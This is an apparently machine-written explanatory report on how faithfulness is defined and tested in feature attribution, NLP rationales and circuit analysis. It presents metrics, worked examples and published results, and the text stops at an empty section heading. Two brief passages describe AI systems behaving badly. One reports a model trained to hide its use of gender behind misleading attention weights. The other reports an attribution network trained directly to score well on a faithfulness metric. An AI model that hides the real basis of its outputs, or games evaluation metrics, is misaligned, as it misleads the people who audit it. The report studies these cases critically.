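# What "faithfulness" means in feature attribution, NLP rationales and mechanistic interpretability

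## What faithfulness asks of an explanation

A neural network computes its output through a very large number of arithmetic steps, and a person who reads them one by one learns almost nothing about why the network produced that output. Researchers therefore look for explanations, which are much shorter accounts of what led a network to a given output. An explanation is faithful when it accurately reflects what the network did to produce that output.

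Three research fields use the word "faithful", but they measure faithfulness differently, and an explanation that passes in one field can fail in another. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance. Work on rationales in natural language processing (NLP) picks out the words that serve as the reason for a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability studies the inside of the network, often by looking for circuits, which are small sets of internal parts that carry out a task.

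### Scores and components

Suppose a network sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It computes one raw number for each class, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Either the logit or the probability can serve as the model's score for a class. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses $s(x)$ for the score of the class that the model predicts on input $x$, and holds that class fixed when evaluating the score on other inputs. The choice between logit and probability can change a result. With two classes, the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ depends only on the difference $d$ between the logits. If a change to the input lowers $d$ from 6 to 4, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982, but an equal drop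 in $d$ from 2 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text, known as the residual stream. Components in each layer read from this stream and add their results to it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025) explains that attention heads read the current and earlier positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work only on the vector at their own position. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into scores called logits, one for each token that could come next.

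Because every component adds to the same stream, its output can influence any component further along. Researchers draw this as a graph with components as nodes and possible influences as edges. A circuit is a sparse part of the graph that is responsible for some behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, which gives 234 nodes in the language model Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B. They also try dividing the MLP blocks into individual neurons, which gives hundreds of thousands of nodes.

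### One prediction explained three ways

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 small, a language model, film reviews built from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Here "great" is a good continuation and "terrible" is a bad one, so the task is effectively a choice between two classes. The score is the logit of the right word minus the logit of the wrong one.

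An attribution for this prediction gives each word a number. It might give "incredible" 2.1, "enjoyed" 1.4 and every other word a value near zero (these numbers are invented). A rationale is a subset of the words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", with no numbers attached. People often get a rationale from an attribution by keeping the few words with the highest values.

Tigges and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of nine attention heads. Some of these heads pick up sentiment at the adjective and the verb and write it to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Other heads read from all three places and write to the end of the text, where the model makes its prediction. When the researchers replaced what the circuit carried at the adjective and verb with values from a review of the opposite sentiment, the predicted sentiment reversed in 97% of cases. They still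 thought they had probably missed some of the circuitry, possibly because the model spreads its representations over many components and layers, or because other parts compensate when an experimenter disables a component.

That experiment is an ablation, which replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with zero (zero ablation), an average over many inputs (mean ablation), or the component's value on a different input (resample ablation, also called activation patching when the inputs are paired). Removal is the corresponding operation on the input, and it deletes or replaces words. The replacement is called the reference value. Both operations can leave the model with an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike its training inputs. If someone deletes "incredible" and "enjoyed" from the review, it begins "I thought this movie was, I it", and a fall in the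 score may come from the broken grammar as much as from the missing words.

### The shared definition

Most authors cite the definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, adopt this wording but call it a loose description. They report that authors mostly define faithfulness ad hoc, through whatever metric they use. This has not changed much since. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still finds a divide between informal definitions and specific tests, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the tests in use are not equivalent.

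Shanklin and colleagues think the disagreement has a simple source. They consider the requirement common to all the tests for attributions and rationales, but incomplete, because an explanation alone does not determine which claim is being made. The rationale "incredible, enjoyed" could mean that the prediction depends on those two words, or that those two words are enough to produce it. One claim can be true when the other is false, and the definition does not specify which is meant. Shanklin and colleagues also speak of accuracy about the model's *behaviour*, where Jacovi and Goldberg speak of its *reasoning process*. This is a substantial change, since anyone can observe behaviour by running the model.

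Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Lyu and colleagues give two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. Asking people which words *they* would rely on, and presenting their answer as the model's explanation, would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. Lyu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Pruthi and others trained a model to put almost no attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. A user who took the attention weights as an explanation would have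 judged the model free of gender bias.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the existing tests. They made these assumptions explicit so that people could debate them, not necessarily because they endorsed them. Each assumption has a fairly simple counterexample.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this holds, a method that gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions must be unfaithful, and an explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a decision tree, should make the same ones as the model. Lyu and colleagues object that merge sort and bubble sort return the same ordered list for every input but use different steps, so it would be odd to demand one explanation for both.

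It is harder to say whether trained networks also behave like this. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock, and reported two different algorithms. Both place the numbers on a circle. "Clock" networks add the two angles, while "Pizza" networks average the two points and work out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Part of the evidence came from the logits. The Pizza formula has an extra factor, $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add and $w$ is a frequency, so the logit for the right answer should vary with the distance between $a$ and $b$. It clearly did in one kind of network and mostly did not in the other.

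*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. The researchers downloaded trained networks of both kinds from the original study and analysed whole groups of neurons together. Both kinds formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation, and the researchers concluded that both architectures implement the same algorithm. So the sorting example stands, but the neural one is contested, even though both groups had complete access to these tiny networks.

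The *prediction assumption* makes a similar claim about one model on two inputs. It holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Robustness tests rely on this assumption when they count an explanation as unfaithful because it changes a lot between two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs. Lyu and colleagues give the example of two pictures of a cat that differ only in the length of the fur. A model might recognise the cat by its body shape in one picture and by its ears in the other, with about the same confidence. A faithful explanation would then have to change from body to ears, and the robustness test would wrongly count it as unfaithful.

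The third, the *linearity assumption*, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of each other. An attribution needs something like this to give each word its own number. Negation is an everyday counterexample, because what "doubt" contributes to "don't doubt it" depends on the "don't". Tigges and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream that runs from negative to positive sentiment, and measured where negated words like "doubt" fell along it at different layers. They tested only 27 examples. Between the first and tenth layers, the value at the negated word changed sign in 78% to 100% of them, depending on how the researchers had located the direction.

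Features also fail to contribute independently when they are redundant. Suppose a classifier scores a review 1 if it contains "incredible" or "enjoyed" or both, and 0 otherwise. When a review contains both words, removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1. If the words contributed independently, removing both would change the score by the sum of the separate changes, which is 0.

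### Why every test is indirect

Researchers need these assumptions because they cannot compare an explanation directly with the model's true reasoning. Anyone with the weights can compute every activation, but nobody has a correct account of the reasoning in the terms the explanation uses, whether those are words, concepts or steps. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, there are no labelled examples of faithful explanations to learn from. Correct answers to the task do not help either, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too.

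Explanations can help their users without being faithful, so measuring their usefulness does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

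So a test has to check for something that should follow if an explanation is faithful. Lyu and colleagues sort the existing tests into six types.

| Type of evaluation | What the tester observes | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic | Whether the explanation obeys a rule that faithful ones should obey, such as changing when someone randomises the model's weights | Passing is not proof, and the rule itself may be wrong |
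| Predictive power | Whether a person, another model or a simple rule can predict the model's output from the explanation | The explanation may give the answer away |
| Robustness | Whether the explanation stays stable across nearly identical inputs and outputs | The model's own reasoning may be unstable |
| Perturbation-based | How the output changes on removal of the parts with high or low importance | Features interact, and the altered input may be off-distribution |
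| White-box | Whether the explanation finds the right answer where the task or model makes that answer known | Success in a simple case may not carry over |
| Human perception | Whether the explanation matches what people would point to | This measures plausibility |

White-box evaluation comes closest to a direct comparison. In one version, researchers shuffle the labels of a set of reviews so that the text no longer predicts them. They then change every article to "the" in the reviews with a positive label and to "a" in the others. Any model that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, so an explanation that highlights other words is wrong. This works because the researchers planted the reason, which they cannot do for a model that already exists.

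Lyu and colleagues recommend the axiomatic, predictive-power and white-box types, with caveats, but not perturbation. This is awkward for the fields discussed here, which mostly use perturbation. Attribution and rationale research alters the input, and circuit research similarly alters the network's internals. The objections to perturbation are serious, but researchers can apply it to any model and any prediction.

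Jacovi and Goldberg object to judging faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will deviate from what the model does on some inputs, and a critic who looks hard enough will find one. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and ask whether that is enough for the intended use.

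"Faithfulness" has two other common uses. It can describe whether the reasoning that a language model writes out with its answer reflects the computation behind that answer, as in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026). A summary or an answer is also called faithful when its source documents support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this property correctness instead, because a model can cite a document that supports its answer without having used it. Both uses differ from the one in this report. In feature attribution, researchers test whether the importance numbers predict how the model's score changes when the input changes. In rationale research, they test whether the selected words are sufficient and necessary for the prediction. In circuit analysis, they test whether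 a small part of the network keeps the whole model's performance on a task when they ablate the rest.

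## Faithfulness in feature attribution as prediction of output changes

Feature attribution researchers usually treat an importance score as a prediction of how the output would change if the feature changed. If a heatmap ranks a bird's head above the sky behind it, covering the head should lower the model's score for "bird" more than covering the sky does. Researchers can test this by covering each region in turn and rerunning the model. On this view, an attribution is faithful to the extent that it predicts the results of such tests.

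### How attribution methods produce the scores

Some of the earliest heatmaps for neural networks use the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's score $f$ changes as one input value changes. For a pixel $p$ with three colour channels $c$, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write the heatmap value as

$$h_p = \left\| \left( \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{p,c}} \right)_{c \in \{r,g,b\}} \right\|$$

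A large value means that a tiny change in the pixel would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all the pixels.

The gradient can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$. The output is 1, and it would be 0 at $x = 0$, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so $x$ gets no credit. A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

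$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

With $x' = 0$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the full change in the output. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but without gradients. Each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that feed it, so that the pixel values add up to $f(x)$.

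Other methods change the input and watch the output. Occlusion, also called feature ablation, removes one feature at a time and records the drop in the score. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present:

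$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

This is the average amount that feature $i$ adds over all the orders in which the features could join. There are $2^d$ subsets, so for most inputs the sum has too many terms to compute exactly, and methods such as Kernel SHAP estimate it from a sample of subsets.

These methods often give different answers for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and others of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Researchers therefore need a way to choose between methods, and they usually do this by removing features and measuring how the output changes.

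### Removing the highest-ranked features first

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, which introduced LRP, reports pixel-flipping experiments on pictures of handwritten digits. One experiment used LRP to find the pixels in pictures of a 3 that counted against reading the picture as an 8. Flipping those pixels, starting with the most negative, eventually made the network classify the 3 as an 8. The same procedure worked less well for turning a 4 into a 9. The picture became a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the score for "9" rose only moderately.

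Samek and colleagues extended pixel flipping from binary pixels to colour photographs. They divided each image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the regions by their heatmap values and replaced them with random colours, most relevant first. After each replacement they ran the classifier again. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

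Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. A larger AOPC is better because it means the score fell quickly when the supposedly important regions were replaced. The researchers replaced 100 regions per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated this ten times to even out the randomness.

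Samek and colleagues compared LRP, gradients and an older method called deconvolution on 5,040 images from each of three collections, with randomly ordered regions as a baseline. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three. On one collection, SUN397, the gradient heatmaps did worse than the random order. They attribute this partly to the classifier, which was trained on a different collection, making its gradients on SUN397 unreliable. They also note that a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes in a particular direction, while the test replaces whole regions. The result is therefore evidence that gradients are poor at predicting the effect of removing regions, but they may still be accurate about tiny changes. The experiments date from 2015 and used classifiers of that time.

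*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two versions now most common for images. *Deletion* sets pixels to zero in order of importance until none are left and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, and a smaller area is better. *Insertion* starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. A larger area is then better, because it means that a few pixels were enough to bring the probability back up.

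A small invented example shows the arithmetic. A classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "bird", and the photograph has four patches: the head, the wing, a branch and some sky. Removing the head lowers the probability by 0.4, removing the wing lowers it by 0.3, removing the branch lowers it by 0.1 and removing the sky does nothing. Assume for now that these effects simply add up, so that a blank image still gets 0.1. If a heatmap ranks the patches in that order, deletion gives this curve:

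| Patches removed | None | Head | Head, wing | Head, wing, branch | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction removed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Probability of "bird" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The area under the straight lines between these points is

$$0.25 \left( \frac{0.9+0.5}{2} + \frac{0.5+0.2}{2} + \frac{0.2+0.1}{2} + \frac{0.1+0.1}{2} \right) = 0.325$$

A heatmap with the opposite order, from sky to head, gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and an area of 0.675. The AOPC of the good order is $(0 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8)/5 = 0.54$, and that of the opposite order is 0.26. Insertion from a blank image gives 0.675 for the good order and 0.325 for the opposite one.

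Petsiuk and colleagues used both curves to test their own attribution method, RISE, which randomly masks an image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average score of the masked images in which it stayed visible. On the image classifier ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, while Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, had 0.123 and 0.677. On another classifier, VGG16, RISE had 0.098 and 0.666. Its deletion score was better on VGG16 than on ResNet50 but its insertion score was worse, which is a reason to compare methods on the same model and not to give a single number much weight.

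*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heatmaps tend to do well at deletion, while spread-out ones tend to do well at insertion because they bring in more of the secondary evidence. The researchers prefer deletion because it starts from the real image and tests inputs close to it, whereas insertion starts from an image very unlike it. This argument is fair for the early part of the curve, but by the end deletion has also produced a nearly empty image. Samek and colleagues avoided this by stopping at 15.7% of the image.

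### Checking the numbers as well as the order

AOPC, deletion and insertion use an attribution only to rank the features, so multiplying every number in a heatmap by ten changes none of the three results. Two other tests check whether the numbers themselves match the changes in the output.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation. The tester picks many subsets $S$ of the features, all of the same size, and replaces each subset with reference values. For each one, the tester adds up the attributions of the replaced features and compares this sum with the drop in the output:

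$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{S} \left( \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i, \; f(x) - f\big(x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]}\big) \right)$$

The notation $x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]}$ means the input with the features in $S$ set to their reference values. A result of 1 is perfect, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative result means that removing the supposedly important features tends to lower the output less than removing others. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate because there are too many subsets to try them all. A set of 100 features has about 17 trillion subsets of ten.

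Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the size of the error instead. They call their measure infidelity:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I} \left[ \Big( I^{\top} \phi - \big( f(x) - f(x - I) \big) \Big)^2 \right]$$

Here $I$ is the change the tester subtracts from the input. The product $I^{\top} \phi$ is the output change the attribution predicts, and $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so zero is perfect. The tester chooses which changes to try and how often. For example, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches from images, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

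The table below compares four attributions for the bird photograph to show how the tests differ. A 1 means a patch is present, and a 0 means it is absent. To compute the correlation and infidelity, the tester removes one patch at a time, each equally often.

| Attribution (head, wing, branch, sky) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
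|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.325 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.06, 0.04, 0 | 0.325 | 0.78 | 0.038 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.325 | 1.00 | 5.27 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.675 | −1.00 | 0.10 |

Every attribution that ranks the patches correctly gets the same deletion area, even one that gives the wing a fifth of its real effect. The correlation is lower for that attribution, but it ignores scale, so numbers that are all ten times too large still get a perfect score. Infidelity penalises those numbers so heavily that they score worse than the completely reversed attribution, even though they are much more useful to someone who only wants to know which patches matter most. Infidelity or a similar measure is still needed when the attribution is meant to show how far the probability will fall.

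### One input, one model and no internal steps

These tests each evaluate the explanation of one input at a time. A heatmap for one photograph of a bird can pass without revealing anything about how the model treats birds in general, and Bhatt and colleagues leave feature importance across a whole dataset to future work. The tests also keep the model fixed. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the tester learns about the model only through its scores on different inputs, which excludes procedures that retrain the model after removing features.

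The tests therefore cannot support any claim about the steps inside the model. If two networks give the same output for every input, any attribution will get the same test result on both, even if one network resembles merge sort and the other bubble sort. People who want to know how the network computes its answer will see this as a serious gap, but it may not matter to someone like a loan applicant, who wants to know what a decision depended on.

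The best argument for these tests is that they evaluate a heatmap by how the model's output changes. Before deletion and insertion, researchers often judged a heatmap by whether it covered the object that people had marked in the image. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A heatmap that highlights the road would be right about the model, but it would score lower when compared with a box that a person drew around the car. It would score better on deletion, because covering the road lowers the model's score for "car".

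The tests are also easy to run on almost any model. They need no human labels, since the tester explains whatever class the model predicts, and no access to the weights. The same procedure works for images, text and tables, and for models other than neural networks. Samek and colleagues reported in 2015 that running two versions of their test on 5,040 images took about 36 hours on one workstation. The tests also reveal failures that would have been hard to discover by eye, such as the finding that gradient heatmaps could do worse than a random order.

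Petsiuk and colleagues call their tests causal and say the tests help to show whether an explanation is the true cause of the decision. This is reasonable if "cause" means a part of the input whose removal changes the output. It also assumes that the output changes because the feature is gone, not because of what the tester put in its place.

### When features interact

In the bird photograph, the effects of the patches added up, but in real models effects often do not. For example, "incredible" and "enjoyed" are redundant for the earlier review classifier. Removing either word alone does not change the score, so each word's attribution should be 0. Removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two attributions should add up to 1, which is impossible if each is 0.

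*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed that this problem is general. It defined a property called Sensitivity-*n*, which holds when the attributions of any $n$ features add up to the change in the output from removing those features together. It proved that the methods it studied have this property for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they all give the same attributions. One number per feature cannot represent how features work in combination.

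This is a strong objection to the idea that every feature has one true importance. Yeh and colleagues offer a partial reply, which is to ask which attribution makes the best predictions for a given set of changes. The answer is a least-squares fit, the same calculation that draws the best line through scattered points:

$$\phi^{*} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[ I I^{\top} \big] \Big)^{-1} \, \mathbb{E}\Big[ I \, \big( f(x) - f(x - I) \big) \Big]$$

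They proved that several familiar methods each give the best possible attribution for a different kind of change. When the tester makes only a single fixed change, the inverse in the formula does not exist and many attributions do equally well. The last column applies their results to the review.

| What the tester changes | Best attribution | Scores for "incredible" and "enjoyed" |
|---|---|---|
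| One feature, by a tiny amount | The gradient | Not defined, since a word is either there or not |
| One feature at a time, removed completely | Occlusion | 0 and 0 |
| All features at once | Any that add up to the total change, as Integrated Gradients do | Any two numbers that add up to 1 |
| Subsets of features, mostly very small or very large ones | Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 |

So a score of zero and a score of one half can both be right, because they predict the effects of different changes. If a person intends to edit one word, the zeros are the better prediction. The drawback of this reply is that an importance score means nothing until someone states which changes it is supposed to predict, and few heatmaps include that information.

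Infidelity can also show how much the additive scores leave out. Suppose the tester removes "incredible", "enjoyed" or both, each with probability 1/3. The best attribution then gives each word a score of 1/3. It predicts a drop of 1/3 when one word is removed, but the real drop is 0. When both are removed, it predicts a drop of 2/3, but the real drop is 1. Every prediction is off by 1/3, so the infidelity is 1/9. Error that remains even with the best attribution is a sign that the features interact.

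Deletion gives no such warning. The curve for the review is 1, 1, 0 whichever word is deleted first, with an area of 0.75. Neither order can do better, even though the score looks poor. Some recent methods report the interaction separately. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) splits a prediction into one function for each feature and a remainder that holds the effects of combinations. This is less misleading than forcing everything into single numbers, but the reader has to interpret the remainder.

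### How researchers use the tests now

Most researchers now run these tests from software toolkits. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, counted nine faithfulness metrics in the Quantus toolkit, compared with one or two in most competing toolkits. They used Quantus to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets, with logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models. Some of the software still was designed for images, because the tests came from image research. To run Quantus's version of pixel flipping, they had to convert each table row into image format, with each feature treated as a pixel.

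One of their two faithfulness metrics, Faithfulness Estimate, checks how well the attributions line up with the changes in the prediction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by accuracy and averaged the results within each group. For inputs that all three models classified correctly, the group averages ran from 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation, from 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. (Their table reverses the signs, so that lower is better for every metric.)

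Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation scores far better than the other methods because it changes the input in much the same way as the metric does. The proof by Yeh and colleagues supports this, since it shows that occlusion is the best possible attribution when the tester removes one feature at a time. With the other metric, pixel flipping, which uses only the order of the features, the gap nearly disappears. For models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) between 70% and 75%, the averages were 0.488 for feature ablation, 0.495 for LIME and 0.500 for Kernel SHAP, where lower is better. Feature ablation still came first in nine of the ten groups, but only by about 0.01 or less. So in these tables, either the three methods mostly agreed about which features to remove first or their disagreements hardly affected the score.

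*DeepFaith* (2025) trains a network to produce attributions that score well on faithfulness metrics. On one task, with a multilayer perceptron as the model, its faithfulness correlation was 0.961, while seven standard methods, including Integrated Gradients and LIME, scored between 0.14 and 0.19. The researchers attribute this result to optimising a correlation directly. On the same task, its deletion area was 0.551, which is worse than the standard methods' 0.478 to 0.496. Training on a metric is legitimate if users care about exactly the changes it tests, but it makes a high score on that metric weak evidence of faithfulness in any wider sense.

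The earliest comparisons had a milder form of this problem. LRP won the AOPC comparison in a paper whose five authors had all worked on the paper that introduced LRP, and RISE won on the deletion and insertion curves introduced alongside it. Samek and colleagues argued that the AOPC test did not favour LRP, because replacing regions is unrelated to how LRP distributes the score.

Caicedo and colleagues choose their tests more cautiously. They use faithfulness correlation for tabular data, but for image heatmaps they delete whole regions, because the heatmaps they study are too coarse to test by removing single pixels. They write that no single metric is neutral between families of methods, so they report several and state the bias of each where it matters. They also built an artificial problem in which they knew every feature's true contribution. On that problem, their method scored 0.989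 for reproducing the true functions, compared with 0.966 for Kernel SHAP and 0.922 for Integrated Gradients.

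## Faithfulness in NLP rationales as sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Someone who offers "superb, loved" as the rationale for a model's positive prediction about a review claims that the model based its prediction on those two words. If that is true, the model should make nearly the same prediction from those words alone, but not from the rest of the review. Researchers test the first consequence with sufficiency, the drop in the predicted class's probability when they keep only the rationale, and the second with comprehensiveness, the drop when they remove it.

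A rationale also has to be short, because a whole review would pass both tests without showing the reader which parts of it mattered to the prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), an early paper on networks that select their own rationales, therefore requires a rationale to be "short and sufficient".

### The ERASER benchmark

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven existing datasets into one format so that researchers could compare methods on the same tasks. In Movie Reviews, the task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative. In FEVER, it is to decide whether a source text supports or refutes a claim, and in Evidence Inference, whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. The average text length ranges from 16 tokens in one dataset to 4,761 in another. In every dataset, people marked the passages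 that support the right answer.

Those human marks allow a test of plausibility, since a method can score well by highlighting what people highlighted. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues use only the model. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j \qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

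where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale. A low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score are good. Both can be negative, if the model becomes more confident with less text.

Suppose a classifier assigns "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the sentence "The acting was superb and I loved the ending" and 0.55 for an empty text. The table compares four rationales, using invented probabilities.

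| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Probability from the other words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, loved | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| superb | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| acting, ending | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| the whole sentence | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.40 |

The word "superb" is nearly enough to produce the prediction by itself, but removing it hardly changes the prediction because "loved" supports the same one. A rationale can therefore score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness. The whole sentence does best on both, so rationales have to be compared at the same length.

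To turn an attribution into a rationale, the tester has to decide how many of the top-ranked words to keep. DeYoung and colleagues suggest the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. They also average over several lengths, taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \Big( m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j \Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of five lengths, $r_k$ is the rationale of the $k$-th length, and at $k = 0$ no words have been removed. If the drops for a 100-word review are 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50, the result is 1.55/6, or about 0.26. They call this AOPC, after Samek and colleagues' measure for images, and define the sufficiency version likewise.

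LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On Movie Reviews it scored 0.187, compared with 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. Attention often agreed better with the words people had marked. Its lead was largest on Evidence Inference, where it scored 0.506 for agreement (on a scale up to 1) and no other method scored above 0.02. Yet removing the words with the most attention barely changed the model's probability, about as little as removing random words. That model was poor at its task, so few removals of any kind affected it much. Still, the result is a clear example of a rationale that people would accept but that fails the test of faithfulness.

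### Faithfulness by construction

Rationale researchers also use "faithful" in a second sense, which involves no measurement. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* describes a model in two parts. A selector $m_s$ reads the text and chooses some words, and a predictor $m_p$ receives only those words:

$$m(x) = m_p\big( m_s(x) \odot x \big)$$

The selector outputs a mask, a list with a 1 for each chosen word and a 0 for every other word, and $\odot$ applies it to the text. DeYoung and colleagues regard such models as "inherently faithful" because the builder knows exactly which words the predictor used. They therefore did not compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness for these models, and reported only their accuracy and agreement with people.

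The selector and predictor can be trained together using only the correct answers, but this is difficult. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible rationales, so training can only try a sample of them, which makes its estimates noisy. In the ERASER experiments, this training failed on two datasets when the selector had no human rationales to learn from. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) avoids the problem with a framework called FRESH, which trains the parts separately. FRESH marks words using importance scores from a heuristic, then trains a separate predictor on only the marked words.

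Good predictions from the chosen words are evidence that the rationale is sufficient, but the selector may have missed other useful words. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a remedy in which another network predicts the answer from the leftover words. Training rewards the selector for making that network fail, which encourages comprehensive rationales.

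### Answers hidden in the selection

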